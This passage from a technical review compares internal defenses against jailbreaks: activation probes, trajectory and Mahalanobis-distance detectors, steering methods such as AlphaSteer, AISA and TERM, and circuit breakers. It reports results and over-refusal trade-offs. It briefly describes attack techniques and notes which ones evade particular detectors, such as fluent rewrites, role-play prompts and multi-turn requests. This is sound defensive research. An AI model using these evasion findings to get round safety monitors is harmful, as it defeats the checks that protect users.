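A plain average penalizes the probe equally whether the exchange is labeled harmful or harmless. With the weighting, a harmful exchange adds almost no penalty for low scores as long as the probe raises one confident alarm, while the same alarm in a harmless exchange adds a large penalty. This matches how the detector will work, since one flag stops the answer.

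The weighting also removes most of the conflict over the library scene. In the harmful version, once the probe has learned to score the passage that reveals the ending highly, that passage gets nearly all the weight, so the label barely affects the opening. In the harmless version, no later passage scores highly, so the opening keeps a substantial share of the weight and the probe can learn that it is harmless.

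Once trained, the probe smooths its scores with an exponential moving average instead of the 16-token window used in training, so that the software stores only one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores. The two kinds of smoothing differ slightly, and Cunningham and colleagues say they didn't try training with the moving average.

### Which parts of the method matter

Cunningham and colleagues tested variants of the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The exchanges came from red-teamers, people who try to break a system on its developer's behalf, and none of the probe's training data came from the same people. Attacks succeeded most often when the probe had neither the averaging nor the weighting, less often when it had one of them, and least often when it had both.

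The weighted loss did better than using the highest probability so far as the prediction at each position. This running maximum resembles the way a streaming detector works, but only the highest-scoring position then affects training, which can make learning difficult. The weighted loss also did better than a version that moved gradually from ordinary probabilities to the running maximum. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse.

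When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and more succeeded with every smaller selection of layers. This may be because the signals for harm and refusal are strongest at different depths, and a probe that reads every layer can combine them. An all-layer probe still takes little compute. By the paper's estimate, it needs about 377,000 operations per token on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, compared with 8 billion for a small external classifier.

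Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the 1.4% may be too low, because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. The red-teamers' attacks were also a fixed collection, not designed against this probe. At the same threshold on WildChat, the probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. WildChat contains mostly everyday conversations, so a low false positive rate there doesn't guarantee a low one on chemists' requests.

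### When technical words set off the probe

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trace such false alarms to how probes combine scores. Weighted losses and maximums both let a few tokens dominate, so a probe can learn to react to the name of a pathogen rather than to what the user wants to do with it. Cunningham and colleagues still saw these false alarms after including plenty of harmless scientific text in their training data, which suggests to He and colleagues that more data would not be enough.

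Their method keeps the 16-token windows but replaces the weighting with an average of the eight highest window scores, which it uses to compute one loss for the exchange. A second loss term penalizes variation among the scores of the more suspicious windows in harmless exchanges. They don't apply this penalty to harmful exchanges, where evidence may appear in several separate places, and found that applying it there made detection worse.

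In one comparison, the new method raised the AUROC from the earlier probe's 0.974 to about 0.982, closing 31.2% of the gap to a perfect score. The share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by 35.55%, a gain that the AUROC hardly reflects. The method also beat the earlier probe on conversations about chemical weapons for all three models tested. It gained much less on a general collection of high-stakes conversations, where another probe was sometimes slightly better. Those conversations averaged about 300 tokens, a tenth of the length of the weapons-related ones, so there was less text to spread the evidence over.

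A single very high token score could raise the scores of all eight selected windows, because the windows move forward one token at a time and each token belongs to up to 16 of them. He and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case when they describe the eight windows as a requirement for evidence from several places. The method probably works at least partly because training pushes down the scores of the highest windows in harmless text, and the variance penalty adds to this effect.

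*SingProbe Technical Report*, from Ant Group, raises a different objection to the weighted loss. At the start of training, the probe's scores are close to random, and the weighting could amplify whichever tokens happen to score high. SingProbe therefore starts with equal token weights and gives more weight to suspicious tokens only as the probabilities across tokens begin to differ. The severity of the problem depends on the probe's initial parameters. If they are all zero, every token gets the same score, so the original method also starts with equal token weights.

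SingProbe also changes the training data. A model without safeguards writes harmful prompts, and another writes harmless prompts on the same topics with similar vocabulary. Each harmful prompt is paired with both harmful answers and refusals, so the probe can't judge an answer from the prompt alone. This applies the idea behind the matched questions about making a bomb and a cake to a much larger set.

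### Manifold trajectory kinetics

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), from Zhang and colleagues, follows how a prompt's position changes from one layer to the next, whereas a probe that joins the activations from all layers treats them as one list of numbers. MTK can be trained on ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, without jailbreak examples.

The method runs 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts through the model and stores each prompt's last-token activation at every layer. For a new prompt, it gets the activations the same way, then ranks all 1,600 references from nearest to farthest at each layer. It then averages the ranks of the 10 nearest harmless references. If the 10 nearest references are all harmless, the average is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 200 harmful references are nearer than any harmless one, the average is at least 205.5.

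For a model with 32 layers, this gives a list of 32 numbers, which Zhang and colleagues call a trajectory. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, then flags unusual trajectories. It splits the data at random until each trajectory is alone, and unusual ones tend to need fewer splits. Zhang and colleagues train the forest only on trajectories from harmless prompts and choose the threshold that flags a given share of them, such as 5%.

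The method relies on a difference in how the model represents harmless and jailbreak prompts across layers. Harmless prompts stayed close to other harmless prompts at every layer. Prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreak prompts, were closer to harmful references in the middle layers, roughly 16 to 20, and moved toward harmless ones after about layer 22. This fits the finding that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while leaving some of the harm signal in place. It also helps explain why a detector that uses a single late layer can miss an attack.

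Zhang and colleagues tested MTK with ten attacks on each of four models. Its AUROC averaged 0.940 and was the highest of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. With its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal with prompts that contain alarming words. HSF, a classifier that uses last-layer activations, flagged 32% of those prompts and caught only 38% of the attacks.

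The OR-Bench comparison favors MTK, because 200 of its 800 harmless references came from OR-Bench. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding OR-Bench prompts to the other detectors' training data. All of those detectors then raised fewer false alarms, but most also caught fewer attacks. HSF's false alarm rate on these prompts fell to 27%, and its detection rate fell to 23%, so MTK's advantage doesn't seem to come from the OR-Bench examples alone.

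AdvBench also appears on both sides, supplying some of the harmful references and the request behind every attack, even though the paper describes the references and the test set as coming from different datasets. This overlap probably matters less than it might seem, because when Zhang and colleagues varied the sources of the reference bank on Llama-2-7B, banks with harmful prompts only from AdvBench did no better on average than banks with none from it. However, these banks averaged an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.938 for the default bank on the attacks in their other ablations.

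Other choices had similar effects. Reducing the bank to 200 prompts of each kind lowered the AUROC from 0.938 to 0.838, and replacing the isolation forest with a simpler outlier method lowered it to 0.814. The default settings scored best in both comparisons, which used attacks from the ten in the main test. The average of 0.940 may therefore be somewhat higher than a developer would get on new attacks with settings chosen in advance.

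### RTV and the Mahalanobis distance

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) introduces Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which also looks for prompts unlike known ones but compares them along the refusal direction. For each of a prompt's last five tokens, RTV computes the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B. These 15 numbers form the prompt's "fingerprint". RTV collects fingerprints from 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, then measures how far a new prompt's fingerprint is from each group.

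Ordinary distance would be misleading here, because some of the 15 numbers vary more than others and many of them rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

x is the new prompt's fingerprint, μ is the group's average fingerprint, and Σ is the group's covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in the fingerprint varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If the fingerprint were a single number, the formula would give its distance from the average in standard deviations.

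RTV's distance accounts for the correlation between layers, so it can detect a combination of similarities that a separate threshold on each layer would miss. Suppose the similarities at two layers have a correlation of 0.9 in harmless prompts, so they are usually high or low together. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average at both layers has a distance of 1.03. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average at one layer and one below at the other has a distance of 4.47, although neither similarity is unusual by itself.

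RTV scores a prompt by its distance to the nearer of the two groups and flags it if the score is above the 95th percentile of the scores of the 200 known prompts. A plain harmful request is close to the harmful group, so RTV doesn't flag it. This makes sense only if the model will refuse the request anyway. An operator who also wants to catch these requests needs another detector.

Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying JB-GCG, a variant of GCG they had built to evade an earlier detector, JBShield. The fingerprints of JB-GCG prompts fell between the harmless and harmful groups. RTV caught all 164 of these attacks at a 5% false positive rate and 81.1% of them at a 1% rate. This test favors RTV because Derya and Sunar had used the same attack to decide what it should detect. The 1% rate also corresponds to only two false positives among the 200 other test prompts.

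Results on older attacks are more informative. Derya and Sunar tested nine of them with 50 prompts each, without changing the detector. Seven of the nine were also used to test MTK on the same model.

| Attack | How it works | MTK, AUROC | RTV, share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | Splits the request into fragments | 0.968 | 100% |
| Zulu | Translates the request into Zulu | 0.949 | 100% |
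| SAA | Combines a template with an optimized suffix | 0.938 | 100% |
| IJP | Uses jailbreak prompts collected online | 0.909 | 96% |
| GCG | Adds an optimized suffix | 0.981 | 88% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable jailbreak prompts | 0.961 | 72% |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite the request | 0.940 | 58% |

In the table, the two detectors did worst on different attacks. RTV's lowest scores are for PAIR and AutoDAN, which produce fluent text, while MTK's lowest is for IJP, where RTV caught 96%. The two columns use different measures and different harmless prompts, so they don't show which detector is better overall.

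Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's poor result on PAIR to activations that are naturally close to those of harmless prompts, and they call this a fundamental challenge for any detector that uses activations. MTK's AUROC of 0.940 on the same attack and model suggests that the difficulty comes at least partly from RTV's 15 numbers, which measure only refusal. PAIR may change that signal while leaving others intact. JBShield caught 77% of the PAIR prompts, but it needed 30 examples of each attack type, whereas RTV and MTK need none.

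## How can the model's computation be changed so that it refuses?

Once a detector flags a request, the simplest option is to block it and return a stock refusal. Steering, which changes the model's activations or output scores, is more flexible because the model writes the refusal itself and the change can be small when the evidence of harm is weak. But steering toward refusal can make the model refuse harmless requests, so most of the work on steering is about when to apply it and how strongly.

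### The same push for every prompt

The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of the refusal direction r to an activation h:

h′ = h + λr

The number λ sets the strength, or dose, and is the same for every prompt. In the earlier two-number example, r = (3, 4) has a length of 5, so a dose of 0.3 raises every activation's score along r by 1.5. Suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5.3. The harmful prompt whose score the suffix attack had lowered to 4.0 now scores 5.5, so the model refuses it. The two harmless prompts rise from 3.0 and 2.6 to 4.5 and 4.1, so the model still answers them. But a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, such as the question about strangling options, might start at 4.5. Its score would then rise to 6.0, and the model would refuse it too.

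The dose raises every score by the same amount, so it has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 5.3 to 3.8 and can't change which prompts score higher than others. A successful jailbreak has usually lowered the refusal signal to the level of harmless prompts, so a dose large enough to make the model refuse the jailbreak will also make it refuse some harmless prompts.

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that adding r can make a model much worse at handling harmless prompts. They computed r from harmful prompts only, by subtracting the mean activation for prompts the model answered from the mean for prompts it refused. Adding r to Llama-3.1-8B's activations stopped every attack in their test, but the model then refused 96% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 7.6%. Gemma-2-9B refused 94%. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 28.4%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school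 mathematics problems, fell from 96% to 1%. Adding a smaller multiple of r would do less damage but stop fewer attacks.

Researchers have tried to reduce false refusals in two ways. The first improves the refusal direction but still applies it to every prompt. Surgical tries to separate the part of the direction that causes false refusals from the part that causes justified ones. The second applies the direction only to some prompts. CAST steers only when a prompt's activation is similar enough to those of known harmful prompts. How often it over-refuses therefore depends on how accurately it detects harmful prompts. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, CAST scored 0% on GSM8K with all three models, apparently because it classified the math problems as harmful. Yet Llama with CAST refused only 10% of XSTest prompts. XSTest covers only prompts that sound alarming, so a low refusal rate on it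 doesn't rule out false refusals of ordinary prompts.

### AlphaSteer: a push that vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, which computes the change from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

Ideally, Δh is zero for every harmless prompt and equal to r for every harmful one. The method approximates this in two steps. It first finds the directions that harmless activations don't use, then learns to steer with only those.

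Suppose that a model's activations have two numbers and that all harmless ones lie along (1, 0), such as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0). The projection P discards the first number and keeps the second. It turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), so nothing is left for the second step to act on. It turns a harmful activation at (1, 2) into (0, 2). The second step then learns a matrix that turns this remainder into the refusal direction. If r is again (3, 4), the matrix has to multiply the remaining number by (1.5, 2). With λ = 0.5, the method makes these changes:

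| Activation | After the projection | Change added |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harmless prompt, (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unusual harmless prompt, (1, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) | (0.15, 0.2) |
| Harmful prompt, (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| Well-disguised harmful prompt, (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The change toward refusal now grows with the activation's distance from the harmless line, without any threshold. The last row also shows that a jailbreak can defeat the method if its activation lies among the harmless ones, because the method then leaves it unchanged. The method would even move an activation on the other side of the line, such as (1, −2), away from refusal, because the matrix reverses the change when the remainder changes sign.

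With real activations, the researcher puts the harmless prompts' activations into the columns of a matrix H and computes HHᵀ. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue measures how far the harmless activations extend along it. In the example, the eigenvalue is 1² + 2² + 5² = 30 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). The projection is P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero.

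Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, while an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096 numbers. So many prompts probably use every direction at least slightly. The method therefore treats the smallest eigenvalues, typically 60% of them, as zero. As a result, the push on harmless prompts is small but not exactly zero, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee a small push on harmless prompts unlike those in the collection.

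For the second step, they ran 2,000 harmful prompts through the model and projected their activations to get a matrix X. A standard regression formula then gives the steering matrix directly, without gradual training:

Δ = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + αP)⁺P

R contains a copy of r for each harmful prompt, the symbol ⁺ denotes a generalized inverse, and α limits the size of the matrix to reduce overfitting.

Tests of the method used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with seven kinds of attack, each applied to 100 AdvBench requests. GPT-4o judged the responses. The average attack success rates below are calculated from the results for each attack, because the published averages don't always match those results.

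| Defense on Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | XSTest refusals | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 7.6% | 81% |
| Fixed dose of r | 0% | 96.0% | 65% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.0% | 15.2% | 81% |
| Surgical | 17.1% | 38.0% | 80% |
| CAST | 16.9% | 10.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 7.3% | 8.8% | 84% |

AlphaSteer did even better on the other two models, cutting attack success from 79.4% to 2.7% on Qwen and from 75.3% to 1.9% on Gemma. XSTest refusals rose by 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points, respectively. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions, judges preferred the steered model's answers over the original's 48–49% of the time. The main weakness was Cipher, an attack that has the model converse in code. It still worked 37% of the time on Llama.

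Sheng and colleagues kept the seven attack types and the 100 test requests out of the training data, so their results are better evidence than a test on familiar attacks would be. The evidence on mathematics is less independent, because the harmless training prompts included 900 problems from the MATH training set, and the method was therefore trained not to steer the model on such problems. They acknowledge they don't know how well AlphaSteer works on large reasoning models.

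They describe the extra computation as negligible. For Llama-3.1-8B, Δ has about 17 million entries, roughly 8% of the number of weights in one layer, and each steered layer needs its own matrix. This adds little computation, but much more than adding a fixed vector does.

### AISA: shifting the output scores

AISA, from Song and colleagues, shifts the output scores according to its estimate of a prompt's risk and leaves the activations unchanged. They trained a probe on every attention head and kept the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate on separate prompts. The risk estimate is the average of these 16 probes' probabilities at the last token of the prompt. The choice of heads matters because head outputs had the lowest average accuracy of the 15 places they probed in each layer, but the best individual heads beat every other place. In a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, each head produces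 128 numbers per token, so the 16 probes need only about 2,000 learned weights in total.

The shift starts at an estimate of 0.4, and AISA forces a refusal from 0.85 upward. In between, it moves the model's scores part of the way toward a set of scores that favors a refusal:

new score = old score + λ × (refusal score − old score)

Suppose λ, the weight on the refusal scores, rises evenly from 0 at a risk of 0.4 to 1 at a risk of 0.85. The model scores "Sure" at 5 and "Sorry" at 3, while the refusal scores for those words are 0 and 6. At a risk of 0.45, λ is 1/9. "Sure" falls to 4.4 and "Sorry" rises to 3.3, so the model will probably still answer. At a risk of 0.55, λ is 1/3, and "Sorry" now scores higher, at 4.0 against 3.3 for "Sure". A modest shift at the start can be enough to produce a refusal because an answer's opening words largely determine what follows.

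For medium-risk prompts, AISA also runs a small beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once to keep the text fluent. This takes extra computation, so the method seems not to meet the single-pass standard that Song and colleagues set for such defenses.

They first tested the risk estimate as a detector on 13 datasets. They trained the probes on about 8,000 prompts from a mixed collection called ALL-4, and eight of the test datasets were not part of it. Average accuracy on those eight ranged from 91.0% with GPT-OSS-20B to 94.0% with Llama-2-13B. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, used as an external classifier, also averaged 94.0%. This is impressive for probes with so few weights, although accuracy doesn't measure how many attacks the probes would catch at a very low false positive rate.

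Accuracy also varied widely between datasets. The Llama-2-13B probes classified 99.8% of AdvBench correctly but only 75.3% of AEGIS 2.0, a manually labeled collection. They scored 77.6% on a test that mixed forbidden questions with harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, even though ALL-4 included examples of this kind. The probes easily recognize plainly harmful requests, and most of their errors are on prompts where the harm is a matter of judgment.

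The Llama-2-7B probes also detected attacks aimed at another model. They were 98.3% accurate on a test with jailbreaks built against Llama-2-7B, and 91.2% accurate on one with jailbreaks built against Mistral-7B. These tests covered nine kinds of attack. Song and colleagues left out GCG because, they say, it takes a lot of computation, rarely transfers between models, and often fails if someone rewords the prompt slightly. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defense.

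The test of the complete defense is narrower. It covers three models, all fine-tuned without safety training, and uses average StrongREJECT scores instead of attack success rates. Scores range from 1 (the response gave no help) to 5 (it fully helped). The results on HarmBench were as follows.

| Model | No defense | AISA | Standard safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.07 | 1.05 | 1.74 |
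| Llama-2-7B | 2.75 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.43 | 1.05 | 1.34 |

AISA also scored lower than the other added defenses on all three models. SCANS, the only one of them that steers activations, scored 2.32, 1.62 and 1.58. Song and colleagues suggest that AISA could be a lightweight alternative to safety training. The table supports this for Mistral and Llama-3.1, but Llama-2's own safety training worked better. These scores are averages, so they are a poor guide to how often a defense fails. A score of 1.2 could mean that every response helped very slightly, or that one in twenty helped fully and the rest didn't help at all.

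Testing AISA at different thresholds shows the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Song and colleagues tried several thresholds on the standard, safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many harmless prompts it refused out of the 250 in XSTest and the 300 in OKTest, a similar collection.

| Setting | Average score on ALL-4 jailbreaks | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
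| Force refusal from 0.5, no gradual shift | 1.24 | 23 | 88 |
| Shift from 0.15, force refusal from 0.85 | 1.12 | 47 | 95 |
| Shift from 0.4, force refusal from 0.85 | 1.30 | 14 | 62 |

They chose the last setting, which gives up a little protection for fewer false refusals. Llama still refused 62 prompts at this setting, or 21% of OKTest. Some of these refusals probably come from Llama's own safety training, since the version without that training refused 33 of the same prompts with AISA at the same setting. Scores on four general tests of mathematics, reading and knowledge changed by at most 0.03 percentage points on two models, presumably because few such questions have a risk estimate above 0.4.

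### TERM: steering without a refusal direction

AlphaSteer and AISA both learn what harm looks like from labeled prompts. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, try to avoid this by watching how widely the model spreads its attention while it writes. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and the weights add up to 1. Their entropy measures how evenly the head spreads them over n tokens:

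H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12.

The software averages the entropy over all heads in one layer. It first computes this average for the last part of the prompt as a baseline, because some harmless prompts spread attention more widely than others. While the model writes, the software subtracts this baseline and a small margin from the entropy of the most recent tokens. It divides the difference by a running measure of how large such differences have been, then applies a sigmoid to get a number between 0 and 1. C is an exponential moving average of these numbers, so lasting deviations affect it more than brief ones.

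The value of C determines how much the software changes the layer's update, which is the layer's output minus its input. The software multiplies the update for the most recent tokens by

ω = 1 − βC

and sets ω to −1 if it would fall any lower. Suppose a layer normally turns (1, 2) into (4, 6), so its update is (3, 4), and β is 2. With C at 0.1, ω is 0.8 and the output is (3.4, 5.2). With C at 0.5, ω is 0 and the layer has no effect. With C at 0.9, ω is −0.8 and the output is (−1.4, −1.2), so the layer now moves the activation in the opposite direction.

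It isn't obvious why running a layer partly in reverse should make a model refuse. Dang and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-8B, it moved the average activation for GCG attacks toward the refusal direction and the average for XSTest prompts away from it, but this finding doesn't explain why the shift happens. The method also uses some labeled data, because they chose the layer for each model by how well its entropy separated AdvBench and HarmBench requests from GSM8K problems. The two groups of prompts differ in topic and style as well as harm.

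TERM was tested on seven kinds of attack and compared with seven other defenses, with GPT-4o as the judge. The strongest competitor was AdaSteer, which adjusts how strongly it steers based on an activation's position along a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction. The over-refusal rate is the average across XSTest and OKTest.

| Model | Attack success: none / AdaSteer / TERM | Over-refusal: none / AdaSteer / TERM |
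|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% / 8.1% / 3.0% | 5.6% / 2.1% / 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% / 8.3% / 1.6% | 5.0% / 8.9% / 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% / 14.1% / 10.7% | 13.7% / 7.2% / 6.8% |

On AlpacaEval, answers with TERM were about as good as those without it, with win rates between 48.8% and 51.9%. Llama kept 94.3% of its speed. TERM also lowered over-refusal on all three models, which a fixed push toward refusal can't do. TERM may do this because its reversed updates move XSTest activations away from refusal.

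Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that it needs careful balancing. Without the prompt baseline, Llama failed to give a useful answer to 77.8% of the harmless prompts, and without the moving average it failed on 83.4%. When the software could shrink the layer's update but not reverse it, attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time, almost as often as with no defense. Changing the numerical settings made little difference on Llama.

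The gains were much less consistent on nine other models. Attack success fell from 55.4% to 13.0% on Qwen3-1.7B but only from 33.3% to 31.6% on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma3-4B it fell from 57.3% to 36.7%, but over-refusal rose from 8.7% to 11.7%. Over-refusal also rose on Qwen3-14B, from 2.9% to 7.4%. The results on the three main models therefore don't reliably predict how well TERM would work on a new one. Dang and colleagues leave attacks designed against TERM and attacks spread over several turns to future work.

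TERM's results look similar to AlphaSteer's, but they don't show which method is better. Dang and colleagues didn't test AlphaSteer, and the two papers report different attack success rates even for the same undefended model. AIM, a well-known persona jailbreak, succeeded against undefended Qwen2.5-7B 75% of the time in the AlphaSteer tests and 8% of the time in the TERM tests. Results for other defenses differ just as much. On Gemma-2-9B, Jailbreak Antidote let through 99% of GCG attacks in the AlphaSteer tests and 2% in the TERM tests.

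### Skipping whole layers

A simpler remedy is to skip any layer whose update helps a jailbreak succeed. The next layer then receives the skipped layer's input, as it would in TERM with ω at 0. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) chooses which layers to skip separately for each prompt. Tensor decomposition reduces each layer's activations to 20 numbers, from which a small classifier estimates the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak. The defense skips every layer whose estimate exceeds 0.7.

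The only model tested was a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its ability to refuse removed, which makes it easier to credit any improvement to the defense instead of the model's safety training. Skipping layers suppressed 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention blocks suppressed 61 jailbreaks and left 92 answers intact.

Kadali and Papalexakis counted a jailbreak as suppressed if the output was cut short, repetitive or incoherent, so in some of the 78 suppressed jailbreaks the model may have stopped working properly rather than refused. They also don't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks succeeded without the defense. If 10 of those 78 would have failed anyway, the defense stopped only 68 of the remaining 90.

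A sample of 100 is enough to show that an effect exists but too small to measure it precisely. If the prompts were a random sample of jailbreaks of this kind, the true suppression rate would probably lie between about 69% and 85%. The difference between 78 and 61 is unlikely to be due to chance, so skipping whole layers probably works better than skipping attention blocks. The difference between 94 and 92 is too small to be meaningful. The six damaged answers to harmless prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 12%, and even 3% would be far too high for a busy service. Even if no answers had been damaged, 100 harmless prompts would have been too few to rule out a rate of 2%.

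A larger sample from the same source would not show whether the defense works on other kinds of jailbreaks. The test and training jailbreaks came from the same collection, and none of the test jailbreaks came from optimized attacks such as GCG. Kadali and Papalexakis also don't report skipping the same number of other layers for comparison. The chosen layers may have no special role, since disrupting any part of the model might break a jailbreak. They acknowledge that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to recognize doesn't necessarily cause them to succeed. The answers to harmless prompts may have stayed intact mainly because the classifier skipped few layers for those prompts.

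Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through were role-play prompts that repeatedly told the model to speak as a certain character or never to refuse. Others apparently spread their influence over many layers, so few of the estimates reached 0.7. A lower threshold might have caught more of them, but it would also have made the software skip more layers for harmless prompts.

### Training the change into the weights

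Developers can also make such changes permanent through training. The model then needs no safety prompt or monitoring at run time, but this is retraining rather than an internal defense in the sense used here. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train the model so that its activations on harmful content change greatly while those on harmless content stay nearly the same. A jailbreak may still get the model to start a harmful answer, but the model cannot continue it coherently. Latent adversarial training alters the model's activations in the ways most likely to produce harmful behavior and trains it to behave safely anyway.

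Sheng and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, which reduced attack success to 15.6% on Llama, 13.4% on Qwen and 29.9% on Gemma. AlphaSteer did better on all three. Circuit breakers also reduced general ability much more, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 81% to 48% on Llama and from 96% to 17% on Qwen, though only from 79% to 73% on Gemma. These losses may not be typical, because a method's competitors may not train it as well as its inventors would. But if a trained defense refuses too much, the operator has to train the model again, whereas with AlphaSteer or AISA they only have to change λ or a threshold.

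Both kinds of training have made many automated attacks less successful. But in later tests, human attackers got past models trained either way by spreading a request over several turns of conversation.

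## What is gained and lost by leaving out safety prompts and separate classifiers?

The clearest gain is in computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the cost of an all-layer probe by counting two operations for each number it reads. They took Gemma 3 27B to have 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, which gives

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The exact dimensions hardly matter. If the model had twice as many layers and its activations were twice as long, the probe would still need only 1.5 million operations.

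By the same rule, the 27-billion-parameter model itself needs 54 billion operations per token. The classifier adds about 15% to that, and the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent. The estimate leaves out the extra attention work on long texts and the engineering needed to pass every layer's activations to the probe, but neither could make up a difference this large. It is harder to determine how much worse the probe is at detection.

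### Retraining one layer instead of a whole classifier

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for cheaper ways to detect prompts about biological weapons than screening with a separate model. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the traffic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raises the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%. They considered only prompts because these contain most of the tokens that a service processes.

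They trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set included about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous biology questions, some with disguises not in the training data. Another 2,500 harmful prompts came from red-teamers who had obtained harmful answers. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, so false positives were more common than they would be in ordinary traffic.

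Three of the detectors were linear probes. One read the average activation, and another scored each token and took the highest moving average. The third, the suffix probe, added a passage to the prompt about whether the conversation contained harmful biological information, then read the activation at the last token. A fourth detector used a retrained copy of the model's final layer, which completed the same passage with "harmful" or "not". This detector shared all the earlier layers with the protected model, whose own final layer was unchanged.

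They compared these with ordinary classifiers of several sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and weights the range below 1% as much as the range above it. Costs are given as percentages of the cost of running the protected model.

| Detector | Added cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Average-activation probe | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier costing 0.6% |
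| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a classifier costing 25% |

The compute figures are illustrative, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's dimensions. Most of the compute the retrained layer uses seems to go to processing the added passage, since the suffix probe alone uses 3%. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. On data like its training set, the retrained layer had much higher error than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that building on a larger model helped the retrained layer generalize.

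They then used each lightweight detector to select which prompts to pass to a full-size classifier. The compute this cascade needs is the detector's compute plus the full-size classifier's compute multiplied by the share of prompts passed on. If the total is limited to 5% of the full-size classifier's compute, the retrained layer uses 4.25%, so it can pass on only 0.75% of harmless prompts, while the moving-average probe can pass on 4.9%. The probe was therefore the better first stage at limits below 5%, even though the retrained layer was the better detector. Either one cut compute more than tenfold without much loss of performance, and Anthropic later deployed a cascade with a probe as its first stage.

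None of these detectors had been tested against attackers trying to evade them. The red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the new detectors, which the researchers built on Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might hold up less well than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. A cascade adds another weakness, since an attack that gets past the first detector never reaches the second. The researchers say the detectors would need testing against direct attacks before deployment.

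### Access, refitting and sharing

A probe can run only where someone can read the model's activations, so Hazimeh and colleagues assume that the defender hosts the model. A company that uses a model through an API usually receives only text, and perhaps some token probabilities, so it can't add a probe. The developer of a closed model can add one, but the developer then decides what the probe detects and where to set the threshold. For example, a bank that wants its assistant to refuse a particular kind of question can't adjust the developer's probe.

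The probe's weights are also specific to the model. The 2,000th number in layer 18 has no fixed meaning across models, so a new model generally needs a new probe. To build it, the developer has to run the labeled examples through the new model, collect the activations, fit the weights and choose a new threshold. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the system they deployed to protect Sonnet 4.5.

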